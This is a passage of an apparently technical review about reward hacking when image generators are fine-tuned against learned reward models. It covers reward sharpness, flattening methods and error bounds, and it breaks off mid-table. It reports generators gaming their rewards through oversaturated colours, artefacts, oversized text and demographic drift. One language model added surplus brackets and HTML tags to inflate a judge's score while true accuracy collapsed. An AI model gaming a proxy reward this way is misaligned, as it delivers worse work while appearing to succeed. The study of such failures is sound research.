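Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common these other causes are in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting weights. An adversarial change that also shifts the copies' average output probably uses a feature of the data, and they call it a bug if only the attacked network responds. They then counted the successful changes that shifted the copies by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images of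 the two classes. These made up 64.3% of successful changes when each colour value could change by up to 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

In the plotted examples, the loss had a sharp minimum around a bug, but around changes that used data features it was about as curved as around natural images. A measure of curvature might therefore detect bugs but miss invisible features that do predict the label, even though a generator could exploit either.

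### What the preference data leave open

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of the training images, so it doesn't determine how steeply the score changes around them. If we add to r a function that equals zero at every training image, the loss stays the same, however steep that function is at those images. The gradient of r at those images depends on the network's architecture, its pretraining and the details of training.

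Fine-tuning then moves the generator towards images that were rare in the preference data, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lossy compression. A reward model reduces many human criteria to one number, so very different images can get the same score, and adding high-contrast artefacts is often an easier way to raise the score than making a better picture.

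This kind of error can occur without a steep reward. If a hand gains a sixth finger and the score stays the same, r is flat where r* drops. Other parts of the score can then push the generator towards six-fingered hands, because the score doesn't penalize the extra finger.

### How a small ripple takes over the gradient

The earlier example of a ripple on a hill had a constant slope underneath. Giving the hill a top shows where such a ripple leads an optimiser. Let

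r(x) = −½(x − 1)² + 0.01 sin(500x).

The first term is a broad hill that represents true preference and peaks at x = 1. The sine term is a ripple that represents the reward model's error. The slope is (1 − x) + 5 cos(500x), so at x = 0 the ripple contributes 5 of the 6 units of slope. But the ripple can add at most 0.01 to the score, while climbing the hill from x = 0 to its peak would add 0.5.

With very small steps, gradient ascent from x = 0 stops at about x = 0.0035, where the ripple's downward slope cancels the hill's upward slope. By then the score has risen by 0.0133, of which 0.0098 comes from the ripple and only 0.0035 from an increase in true preference.

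Larger steps jump over these traps but are erratic. With a step size of 0.01, the first update moves x by 0.06, across nearly five ripples, and 0.05 of that comes from the ripple's slope. In later updates, the ripple moves x by up to 0.05 in either direction, depending on where x is within a ripple, while the hill moves it by 0.01 or less. Flattening the reward is meant to remove the ripple's slope and keep the hill's.

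A single ripple can stall training, but it can add at most 0.01 to the score. A large rise requires either many ripples or a slope that continues over a long distance. An image has enough directions for many ripples, so a thousand independent ripples of this height could add 10 to the score.

### What builds up over repeated updates

Long slopes are dangerous because small steps along them add up. On the earlier straight ramp, with gradient entries of 0.0001, if each update moves every colour value by a fiftieth of a grey level, then after 50 updates the image has changed by one grey level and the score has risen by 0.31. After 1,000 updates, the image has changed by an easily visible 20 grey levels and the score has risen by 6.2. If the pattern's signs changed at random between updates, 1,000 updates would move a typical value by only 0.6 of a grey level.

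Training also averages the gradient over images, because they all share the generator's weights. Kim and Sim use batches of 32 images. A weight change that raises the score of all 32 keeps its full strength in the average gradient, while changes that differ at random from image to image shrink by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. This favours stronger colours, which might raise the score of nearly every image, over an invisible pattern that works for only one.

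The generator's Jacobian J filters the gradient further. A plain training step of size η changes the image by ηJJᵀg. The singular value decomposition of J splits this into perpendicular image patterns u₁, u₂ and so on:

JJᵀg = s₁²(u₁ᵀg)u₁ + s₂²(u₂ᵀg)u₂ + …,

where sᵢ is the distance the image moves along uᵢ for a weight change of length one in the most effective direction for that pattern. Suppose g has a component of 5 along some fine pixel noise with s = 0.01, and a component of 1 along a shift to warmer colours with s = 1. The noise is five times as strong as the colour shift in g. In the image change, however, their sizes are 0.0005η and η, so the colour shift is 2,000 times as strong.

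Stable Diffusion's decoder also limits how fine-tuning can change an image. It turns a compressed representation of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values into the image's 786,432 colour values. If the decoder stays fixed, small weight changes can move a given image in at most 16,384 independent directions, or one for every 48 colour values. Random pixel noise would keep only about 14% of its length when projected onto the space these directions span.

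But 16,384 directions still leave plenty of room for exploitation, and restricting the weights doesn't solve the problem either. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports severe mode collapse even when training changes only low-rank adapters. The filter does suggest that hacked images should differ from classic adversarial examples. Their flaws should be visible to people and easy for a generator to produce in many pictures.

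### What hacked images look like

The reported failures fit this expectation. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of policy-gradient methods that compare several images for the same prompt, lists artefacts, oversaturated colours and a monotonous style as typical signs of failure late in training. The specific failure depends on the reward. *GDRO* (2026) describes training with a text-recognition program that checks whether the requested words are readable. One picture showed the right words at a slant, which people could read but the program could not, so it scored 0.50 out of 1. After training with Flow-GRPO, the model made the words larger and straight, which raised the score to 1, but the text dominated the image and other details disappeared.

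Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of discrete codes, for about 3,000 reinforcement learning steps per run. The rewards were HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a fine-tuned multimodal language model called ORM that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and a combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO. They tracked the results with eight automatic measures.

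Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered measures of whether the right objects were present. It also produced oversaturated colours, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre, and lower aesthetic scores. PickScore, which none of the runs used as a reward, did not rise consistently in any of them.

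All the rewards also produced structural errors, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the reward models penalise such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with artefacts and one without. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is not clearly better than chance for a sample of this size. The figure for ImageReward was 68%, with ties counted as half. It was 42% for an aesthetic predictor and 39% for MANIQA, a model that rates image quality, so both tended to score the flawed images higher. Grounding DINO gave equal scores in 143 of the pairs. The differences between the images are large and visible, so the reward models are failing to measure them, regardless of how sharp the models are.

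Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward from about 200 example images. It asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. They tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images. The results for the larger Janus-Pro were:

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
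|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPSv2 alone made the images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661 without any attempt to flatten HPSv2, though aesthetics fell somewhat. ORM, by contrast, improved all three grades, as did HPSv2 in the smaller Janus-Pro, where realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452. A weak generator can apparently gain a lot from a flawed reward even while it learns to exploit the flaws. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge and may miss some of the same errors as the reward models.

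### Is access to the gradient to blame?

Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis, from earlier work on large-scale reinforcement learning, that ReFL and DRaFT may be especially prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's gradient directly. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) also describes training with reward gradients as riskier than training with scores alone.

The ripple function shows why this is plausible. Suppose a generator draws x from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 0.01, and a policy-gradient method adjusts m to raise the average score. Averaging multiplies the ripple by exp(−(500 × 0.01)²/2), or about 0.000004. At m = 0, the ripple's contribution to the slope falls from 5 to 0.00002, while the hill's contribution stays at 1. Policy-gradient training should therefore be almost unaffected by errors this narrow.

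Yet reward hacking is common in policy-gradient training. It occurred in all of Hong and colleagues' runs, which used reinforcement learning. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares Flow-GRPO with an adversarial method that keeps training its reward model to tell generated images from reference images. Both reached a PickScore of about 22.8, but the adversarial method's images won 70% of the comparisons on quality. Since image quality can differ this much at the same score, training without g can exploit a reward too.

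Some of this exploitation probably comes from dividing by the spread of the scores, a step that *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* criticises. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores a hundred times as far apart would give the same numbers, so a meaningless difference of 0.001 can have as much influence as a meaningful difference of 0.1.

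*Pref-GRPO* provides some evidence for this. The reward model HPSv2, whose scores for the same prompt are closer together, led to hacking earlier than UnifiedReward did. Replacing the scores with the share of pairwise comparisons each image wins made training more stable, even when the wins were computed from the original scores. The reward model was the same in that case, so the way training used the scores must have mattered.

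Gradient access doesn't always lead to obvious hacking either. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several methods that use g, and tested the resulting models on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. DRaFT-LV, a version of DRaFT that trains only the last denoising step, raised HPSv2.1 from 24.02 to 25.59 but lowered PickScore from 21.02 to 20.96. ReFL raised both scores, HPSv2.1 to 31.08 and PickScore to 21.57. Both methods take gradients from the same reward model, so the difference must lie in how they pass them to the generator and how long they train. PickScore may share some of HPSv2's errors, so its rise doesn't prove that ReFL avoided hacking.

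A generator can lose variety even if the reward has no flaws. Its average score can't exceed the highest score, and it reaches that maximum only if it produces nothing but top-scoring images. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses this to argue that collapse is unavoidable when maximising the expected reward, with or without gradients. Clark and colleagues had instead attributed collapse to deficiencies in the reward. The paper's argument is sound for collapse in the narrow sense, since it would apply even if r equalled r*. It doesn't explain extra limbs or garish colours, which people dislike.

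Reward hacking thus doesn't require access to the reward's gradient, but access may still make it worse. A fair test would train the same generator on the same reward with and without reward gradients, then compare the images at equal scores. Comparing them after equal numbers of steps would be misleading, because reward gradients raise the score much faster.

### One score for every denoising step

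*Explore or Converge?* offers a different explanation. Policy-gradient methods usually score only the finished image and apply that score equally to every denoising step, even though early steps work on nearly pure noise and late steps can change little except detail. According to the paper, this encourages shortcuts that raise the score without improving the picture.

The proposed remedy, SGPO, uses a different reward in each of three stages. Early steps are rewarded more for moving away from the initial noise. Middle steps receive the preference score plus a bonus for exploration, and late steps are penalized for departing from what the original model would have produced. The stage boundaries depend on how much noise remains and how quickly the picture's match to the prompt is changing.

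To compare methods fairly, the researchers trained each one on an aesthetic score until the score rose from 5.51 to about 6.0. With the policy-gradient method DDPO, PickScore fell from 21.29 to 20.99 and ImageReward from 0.916 to 0.897. When they added SGPO to DDPO, PickScore rose to 21.56 and ImageReward to 0.998. SGPO therefore seems to reduce reward hacking at a similar training reward.

It is less clear whether the method does so by giving each stage its own objective. In a separate experiment with PickScore as the reward, the full method raised the aesthetic score from 5.310 to 5.808. A version with the same exploration bonus at every stage achieved 73% of that gain, reaching 5.674. Its share of the gain was smaller on other measures, including 40% for how well images matched their prompts. The late-stage penalty also keeps the generator close to the original model, which could limit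 hacking whatever causes it.

There is a theoretical difficulty as well. The log-probability of a whole denoising sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its T steps, so the gradient of the expected final score is

E[(r − b)(∂log p₁/∂θ + ∂log p₂/∂θ + … + ∂log p_T/∂θ)],

where b is the baseline and pₜ is the probability of step t. The same factor, r − b, multiplies every step. Applying the final score to all of them is therefore the correct way to maximise the expected final score, and doesn't count the reward several times. It does make the gradient estimate noisy, because it cannot tell which step deserves the credit, and this noise may well make training worse.

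The explanation also cannot cover every case. DRaFT-LV sends the reward gradient through only the last denoising step, so early steps receive no reward signal, yet Kim and Sim use DRaFT-LV as their main example of reward hacking.

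## Whether sharp regions are where the reward is wrong

If steepness causes reward hacking, the learned reward r should be least reliable where it is sharpest. Kim and Sim tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K. Throughout training, they recorded the images' PickScore and ImageReward scores and S1, the average drop in reward after a small step down its gradient. Both scores tended to be lower when HPSv2 was sharper around the generated images, with S1 having a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward.

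### What the correlations can support

This test uses PickScore and ImageReward in place of human raters. Kim and Sim note that this works only if the models have different weaknesses. Errors that HPSv2 and PickScore share would tend to raise both scores and hide a decline in quality, so a fall in PickScore is informative. But PickScore and ImageReward may not penalise much of what people object to, and the correlations would then leave those flaws out.

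A bigger problem is that the points come from checkpoints taken during training, and both quantities can change as training goes on. Suppose S1 rises with a correlation of 0.9 with the number of training steps, while PickScore falls with a correlation of −0.9. Even if nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81, almost exactly the reported value. Colour saturation, or anything else that changed steadily during the run, would correlate with PickScore about as strongly as S1 does. Comparing the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, or several runs at the same step, would reduce this problem.

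On the DrawBench prompts, DRaFT-LV lowered PickScore by only 0.06 and raised ImageReward from −0.147 to −0.062, so by one of the two stand-ins the images were better after training than before. A correlation over the whole run may therefore mix a period when the images improved with one when they got worse. The correlation also doesn't show how much quality was lost.

Kim and Sim chose the one-step version of S1 because it correlated best with preference scores. Picking the best of several versions and reporting its correlation tends to overstate the relationship, by an amount that depends on how many versions they tried and how much the results differed. Choosing the version on one run and testing it on another would avoid this.

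The test is also indirect, because the hypothesis is about regions of image space, while each point in the test is an average over many images. Average sharpness could rise as average quality falls even if, at any one checkpoint, HPSv2 judged the sharpest images most accurately. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could take images from a single checkpoint, compute S1 for each, ask people to compare them, and check whether HPSv2 makes more mistakes on the sharp ones. Kim and Sim did recruit 17 people, but had them compare finished models.

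### Close pairs with very different scores

Ackermann and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect errors in sharp regions. They study language models, but this part of the argument works for any generator whose outputs have a distance between them. Suppose true preference r* has Lipschitz constant L, so the true scores of two outputs at most δ apart differ by at most Lδ. If their learned scores differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the reward model must be wrong about that pair. The proof shows how wrong:

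1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer x₁ to x₂ with probability p = σ(r*(x₁) − r*(x₂)), while the reward model predicts q = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)).
2. Since the true scores are close, p lies between 1 − σ(Lδ) and σ(Lδ). Since the learned scores are far apart, q is either above σ(K) or below 1 − σ(K). So p and q differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ).
3. Predicting q when the truth is p raises the expected Bradley–Terry loss by p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is always at least 2(p − q)².
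4. The increase is never negative for any other pair, so averaging over all pairs gives

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where P is the probability that two independent outputs for the same prompt form such a sharp pair.

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the reward model predicts that more than 88% of people will prefer one of the outputs in a sharp pair, when the true figure is at most 62%. The excess loss is at least 2 × (0.881 − 0.622)² × 0.1, or about 0.013. For comparison, predicting 50% for every pair gives a total loss of 0.693. The inequality in step 3 is somewhat loose, and the exact minimum for these numbers is about 0.022. The bound cannot exceed half of P, however steep the reward becomes, because σ(K) is below 1 and σ(Lδ) is at least 0.5.

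The reward model may prefer the same output in such a pair as people do and only overstate how strongly they prefer it. Dividing every score by four would reduce a gap of 2 to 0.5 and remove the guaranteed error, but the gradient would still point in the same direction. A generator that follows the gradient would therefore change its images in the same way, only more slowly.

Conversely, a reward can have a useless gradient and almost no excess loss. The earlier ripple, 0.01 · sin(1000s), changes the slope by up to 10 in either direction, but it changes the difference between two scores by at most 0.02, so it adds at most 0.02²/8, or 0.00005, of excess loss per pair. Excess loss is a fair measure of the harm for policy-gradient methods, which Ackermann and colleagues use, because those methods use only the scores, but it greatly understates the harm for reward-gradient fine-tuning.

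P also depends on the generator. Two images made from different starting noise usually differ in most of their pixels, even for the same prompt. If δ is a small distance in pixel space, hardly any pairs are that close, and the bound is near zero no matter how steep the reward is around each image. The bound is informative only when the generator produces many near-identical images, as in mode collapse.

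### From flat weights to few sharp pairs

A separate result connects sharp pairs to the generator's weights. Ackermann and colleagues assume that each output is a mean, which the weights θ determine, plus Gaussian noise Z with a fixed covariance. Suppose no weight change within the radius ρ_w lowers the average reward by more than S. Changing the weights moves the mean, so the average reward also drops by at most S when the mean moves by up to some distance D. If the gradient of r changes by at most β per unit of distance, the slope of r at the mean is at most

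G = S/D + βD/2 + β · E‖Z‖,

where E‖Z‖ is the average length of the noise. Moving away from the mean can increase the slope by at most β per unit of distance, so the slope stays below K/δ up to a distance of (K/δ − G)/β. Within that distance, two outputs at most δ apart cannot differ in score by more than K. A sharp pair therefore needs at least one output further out, and P is at most twice the probability that the noise is that long.

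How useful this is depends heavily on β. Let K = 2 and δ = 0.5, so that K/δ = 4, and let S = 0.05, D = 0.1 and E‖Z‖ = 0.1. Then:

| Limit on curvature, β | Limit on slope, G | Distance without sharp pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6, or 16 times the average noise length |
| 20 | 3.5 | 0.025, or a quarter of the average noise length |
| 40 | 6.5 | None, because G is larger than 4 |

The result rules out sharp pairs only if the learned reward is already fairly smooth, which is what is in doubt for image rewards.

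The two results also don't combine into a proof that flat rewards are accurate. Flatness can make P small, which makes the lower limit on the error small, but the actual error can be far above that limit. Sharpness in the weights doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either, because it need not produce sharp pairs. The theory does show that frequent sharp pairs mean an inaccurate reward, and that a flat maximum of a smooth reward allows few of them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their method avoids flat but incorrect regions, and that it could even favour them, though they saw no such case in their experiments.

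Several assumptions fit image generators poorly. One is that for every small change in the output, some small change in the weights produces it. Stable Diffusion fails this condition in pixel space because its fixed decoder restricts the directions in which an image can move. Flatness in the weights therefore guarantees nothing about the directions the decoder rules out. Even where the condition holds, the guaranteed distance D depends on the smallest singular value of J, which corresponds to the output direction that is hardest to produce. The paper gives only an upper limit on D, and that limit depends on the largest singular value.

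The assumption about true preference is harder to fix. The constant L must hold everywhere, so the most sensitive case determines it. Suppose misspelling a shop sign changes the image by a distance of 0.5 and lowers r* by 1.5. Then Lδ is at least 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the bound in the earlier example falls from 0.013 to 0.0008 or less. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, such as in the hidden representation of the language model they train. A correct sign and a misspelled one would then be far apart, and L could stay small. But S1 uses pixel distance, so the theorem would no longer apply to the sharpness that S1 measures.

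A good reward has to rise somewhere between a poor picture and a better one, and one can be turned into the other in steps too small to see. S1 will therefore be above zero even for a good reward, and a drop in r over an invisible distance is not necessarily an error. A steep score is suspicious only if it changes faster than people's preferences plausibly could.

### Measurements on language models

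Ackermann and colleagues looked for the link in practice in their Pythia 1B run on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, rather than people, labelled the pairs used to train and test the smaller reward model, so the researchers could measure the smaller model's errors directly.

At the start of each training round, the researchers reset the reference model that a penalty term keeps the generator close to. The gradient with respect to the weights first spiked while the reward rose quickly. Later, the gradient, the sampled sharpness and the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the generator's current outputs fell together. This happened in more than one round, so a single steady trend is a less likely explanation here than for Kim and Sim's result. But all three quantities could still depend on how far a round has progressed. The loss can also fall because the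 two summaries in a pair become easier to tell apart, even if the reward model judges any given pair no better than before.

Another experiment varied the gradient deliberately by training Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the same task with penalties of different strengths on the gradient's size. On 4,096 pairs of outputs, stronger penalties led to a lower Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model, and a strong one brought the loss below its value at the start of training. This is better evidence than a correlation over time. The penalty seems to do more than keep the generator near its starting point, where the reward model was trained, because that alone would not push the loss below its starting value.

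They also trained the 0.5B Qwen model on school maths problems, with a larger language model as judge. A program could check the answers, so true accuracy could be measured directly. The generator learned to raise the judge's score by adding surplus brackets and HTML tags. That score rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The gradient's norm grew as the reward hacking began.

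These results are encouraging, but they concern a different gradient from g. The length of a policy gradient depends on any sharpness of the reward, but also on how much the scores differ between outputs and how strongly the weights affect the output probabilities. It also approaches zero at every smooth maximum, whether the reward is right or wrong there. Text is discrete, so these experiments could not measure how the score changes when the output changes slightly, which is what S1 measures for images.

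### Errors that leave the reward flat

A reward model can have sharp errors or flat errors. In a sharp error, such as the ripple, r changes a lot over a short distance although r* does not. In a flat error, r is smooth but too high or too low over a whole region. For example, a score that ignores extra fingers is too high for every picture of a six-fingered hand.

S1 can be low where the reward is wrong. Suppose true preference is r*(x) = −½(x − 1)², where x is the strength of the colours, and the reward model r adds an undeserved bonus of 0.5x. People like x = 1 best, but r peaks at x = 1.5, where true preference is 0.125 lower. At that peak, r has zero slope and a curvature of −1, just as r* does at its own peak. With ρ = 0.01, S1 is 0.00005 at x = 1.5. At x = 1, r still has a slope of 0.5, so S1 is 0.00505, about a hundred times as high. A rule that favoured low sharpness would therefore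 choose x = 1.5 over the picture people like best.

The Bradley–Terry bound does not detect this error either, because no two close pictures have very different scores. Flattening the reward over a radius of 0.01 would hardly change the error, since the bonus extends much farther than that.

Image rewards seem to have errors of this kind. The unrealistic artefacts that Hong and colleagues observed scored highly under every type of reward they studied, as we would expect if a distorted limb barely changed the score.

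### Confident mistakes in flat regions

Image classifiers show that a network can be both flat and badly wrong. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, prove that flatness protects a classifier against small changes to an image, but only nearby. They use a measure called relative sharpness, which multiplies the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights by the squared length of those weights. For the standard classification loss it equals

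κ = ‖w‖² · ‖f(x)‖² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_k(1 − p_k)],

where w stands for the last layer's weights, f(x) for the features that enter this layer, and p₁ to p_k for the predicted probabilities of the k classes. The bracket shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. With two classes, it is 0.5 when each has a probability of 50%, and 0.0198 when one has 99%. Confidence alone can therefore make the loss 25 times as flat, and the formula doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct.

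Their theorem applies to a trained network at a minimum of its loss. Changing the image by a distance d raises the loss by at most

(Λ²κ / 2a²) · d² + (kmΛ⁶ / 24a³) · d³,

where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the features, a is their smallest length and m is their number. A flatter network has a smaller κ, which shrinks the first term. The second term doesn't contain κ, so flatness has no effect on it. Even with κ = 0, the theorem guarantees that the loss rises by at most ε only up to the distance

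d = (a/Λ²) · (24ε/km)^(1/3).

With 10 classes, 512 features, ε = 0.1 and both a and Λ equal to 1, that distance is 0.078. With Λ = 10, it is 0.00078. As Walter and colleagues say, the bound isn't tight. A network may well remain stable beyond the guaranteed distance, but it would take experiments to find out.

They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They then multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s. This doesn't change the predicted class, but a larger s makes the classifier more confident and its loss flatter, so they could change the flatness without retraining.

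A weak attack, which changed each image in 25 steps of length 0.001, confirmed the local part of the theory. With s = 50, the loss around an example image stayed almost constant at first, then rose suddenly. Images with a flatter loss to begin with usually had wider stable regions around them, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. The stable regions were still too narrow to prevent wrong classifications.

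A stronger attack could change every colour value by up to 8/255. As it proceeded, sharpness rose to a peak at the point where the prediction changed, then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. The altered images ended up in broad, flat regions where the classifier was confident and wrong. Walter and colleagues call such a region the "Uncanny Valley".

Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 raised accuracy under this attack from 0% to 93%, the same as on unaltered images. But the rescaled network still misclassified every altered image that the original network had misclassified. Accuracy rose only because the flat loss left the attack without a usable gradient.

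Sharpness did help identify errors. In one network, a single sharpness threshold separated altered images from unaltered ones with 92% accuracy. The attacks ended in flat regions, so the altered images were presumably the ones with low sharpness, the opposite of what Kim and Sim's hypothesis predicts for rewards. Curvature did not indicate which networks were more robust. A network trained on adversarial images had stable regions about 20 times as wide as an ordinary network's, but its loss was slightly more curved, with a Hessian trace of 1.0 against 0.6.

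These findings do not carry over directly to HPSv2, PickScore or ImageReward. A classifier's loss becomes flat because the softmax function turns large differences in score into probabilities close to 0 or 1, and these three have no such final step. Some other rewards do, including VQAScore, which Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues examine in *Bias at the End of the Score*. VQAScore is the probability that a model trained to answer questions about images answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. The slope of a two-way probability p with respect to the difference in score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. A picture given a probability near 1 therefore lies in a flat region, even if "yes" is the wrong answer.

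### Drift in what the picture shows

Optimising for a reward can also change the subject of a picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with ReNO, a method that keeps the generator's weights fixed and uses the reward's gradient to adjust the starting noise. They ran each optimisation for 100 iterations on one of three single-step generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo or a version of PixArt-α. As a control, they included a score called Incompression, which they computed from the amount of fine detail in the image, without using any training data.

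One experiment used prompts for full-body photos of men or women in ordinary situations, such as riding a bike or holding a book. After optimisation for PickScore, an automatic classifier flagged a larger share of the images as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. The increase averaged 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

In the other, the prompts named an occupation but not the person's race or gender. The researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce, say, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then optimised 1,800 such starting points for each reward and classified the person's apparent race and gender before and after. The classifier compared the CLIP features of each image with those of portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. These are the shares of images whose classification changed:

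| Reward | Black to White | Asian to White | Female to male |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | 93.2% | 16.2% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 38.6% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 25.8% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 11.1% |
| Aesthetic score | 5.7% | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Incompression (control) | 10.4% | 15.0% | 8.8% |

The control matters because the starting points were found by search, and the generators may tend to drift back to the people they usually depict. That tendency could explain changes of around 10%, but not of 80% or more. Minimising the rewards is another check, since it also pushes the noise away from its starting point. It changed only 21% of Black subjects to White with ImageReward and 24% with HPSv2, so most of the drift depends on moving the noise in the direction that increases the reward.

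The same preferences appeared in images that nobody had optimised. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to give higher scores to pictures of whichever gender holds most of those jobs.

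The study did not measure sharpness, such as slope or curvature, so it cannot show whether the optimisation passed through steep regions. Its results look more like flat errors, though, because the score differences also appear between visibly different pictures that were never optimised. A sharp error would depend on tiny details of each picture. A gentle slope that continues from one kind of face to another would be enough to produce the drift.

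Because r* stands for what people would actually judge, the reward models may have learned it correctly if the annotators themselves preferred pictures of White people. The fault would then lie in the preferences rather than in the approximation, and no measure of sharpness could reveal it, since r and r* would agree.

Researchers could compute S1 at each of the 100 iterations to see whether it would have predicted the drift in the person's appearance. If S1 rose well above its level for ordinary pictures before the drift began, a limit on sharpness might have stopped the drift. If S1 stayed at that level throughout, any limit strict enough to stop the drift would also have rejected ordinary pictures.

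## Flattening the reward by perturbing the image

Kim and Sim respond to sharp errors by leaving the reward model as it is and training the generator on a flattened version of its score. In the image half of their method, RSA-FT, each picture gets the lowest score found anywhere within the perturbation radius ρ:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ), where the minimum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

This removes spikes much narrower than ρ, because every point on such a spike has a low score close by, but it widens narrow dips. The asymmetry helps because a generator trained to raise the score exploits scores that are too high.

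### One step down before taking the gradient

Finding the exact minimum is as impractical here as it was for S1, so Kim and Sim again take a single step. Each training update works like this:

1. The generator produces an image x.
2. Backpropagation through the reward model gives the gradient g, which the program scales to length one to get ĝ.
3. The program shifts the image to x − ρĝ, a distance ρ straight down the gradient.
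4. The reward model scores the shifted image, and a second backpropagation gives the gradient there.
5. The program sends this second gradient back through the generator instead of g, treating the shift as a constant.

The generator runs only once, so the extra cost is one more forward and backward pass through the reward model.

The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes with distance, so for a small ρ the gradient at the shifted image is approximately g − ρHĝ. The slope ‖g‖ = √(gᵀg) also has a gradient, which by the chain rule is Hg/‖g‖ = Hĝ. Therefore

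g − ρHĝ = ∂/∂x [ r(x) − ρ‖g‖ ].

To first order, RSA-FT trains the generator to raise the score minus ρ times the slope. With ρ = 0.01, an image that scores 0.1 higher than another also has a higher value on this objective, unless its slope is more than 10 units steeper.

Treating the shift as a constant avoids differentiating through g, which would require second derivatives, and introduces only a small error. When x changes slightly, the shift changes direction but not length, so it moves perpendicular to the gradient. This movement doesn't change the score to first order, so the error is proportional to ρ².

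Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the same link for classifiers in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, training on images shifted by a worst-case step amounts to penalising the length of the gradient. Their penalty can make the classifier itself less steep, because training changes the classifier's weights. RSA-FT keeps the reward model fixed, so the penalty can only steer the generator towards images where the reward is already less steep.

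The penalty also doesn't always weaken the gradient. If an image has slope 3 and ρ = 0.01, the slope after the step is 2.6 when the curvature along the gradient is +40, as it might be at the foot of a peak, and 3.4 when it is −40, as it might be near the top. A small radius therefore weakens the gradient at the foot of a narrow peak but strengthens it near the top. To remove the peak, ρ has to be comparable to its width.

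### Steep but linear rewards

If the reward is exactly linear, the step lowers every image's score by the same amount, ρ‖g‖. The Hessian is zero, so the gradient is still g and training doesn't change. In the earlier example with gradient entries of size 0.0001, every image's score falls by about 0.0009, and the invisible pattern of one grey level still raises the score by 0.31. Using the exact minimum instead of the single step changes nothing, because for a linear function the step already finds the minimum.

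At a small radius, Kim and Sim's diagnostic, S1, mostly measures slope, but their remedy, flattening, changes the gradient only through curvature. A reward can therefore have a high S1 that flattening does not reduce.

If the linear account of adversarial examples is largely right, much of the steepness in image rewards is of this kind. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average length of a classifier's gradient closely predicted how much adversarial changes harmed it, and concluded that an essential part of the vulnerability is first-order. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, provide a more direct comparison. They define normalised curvature as the largest curvature in any direction divided by the slope, so that multiplying a function by a constant leaves it unchanged. They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with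 penalties on curvature, slope or both, and attacked them with image changes of Euclidean length 0.1:

| Training | Slope | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
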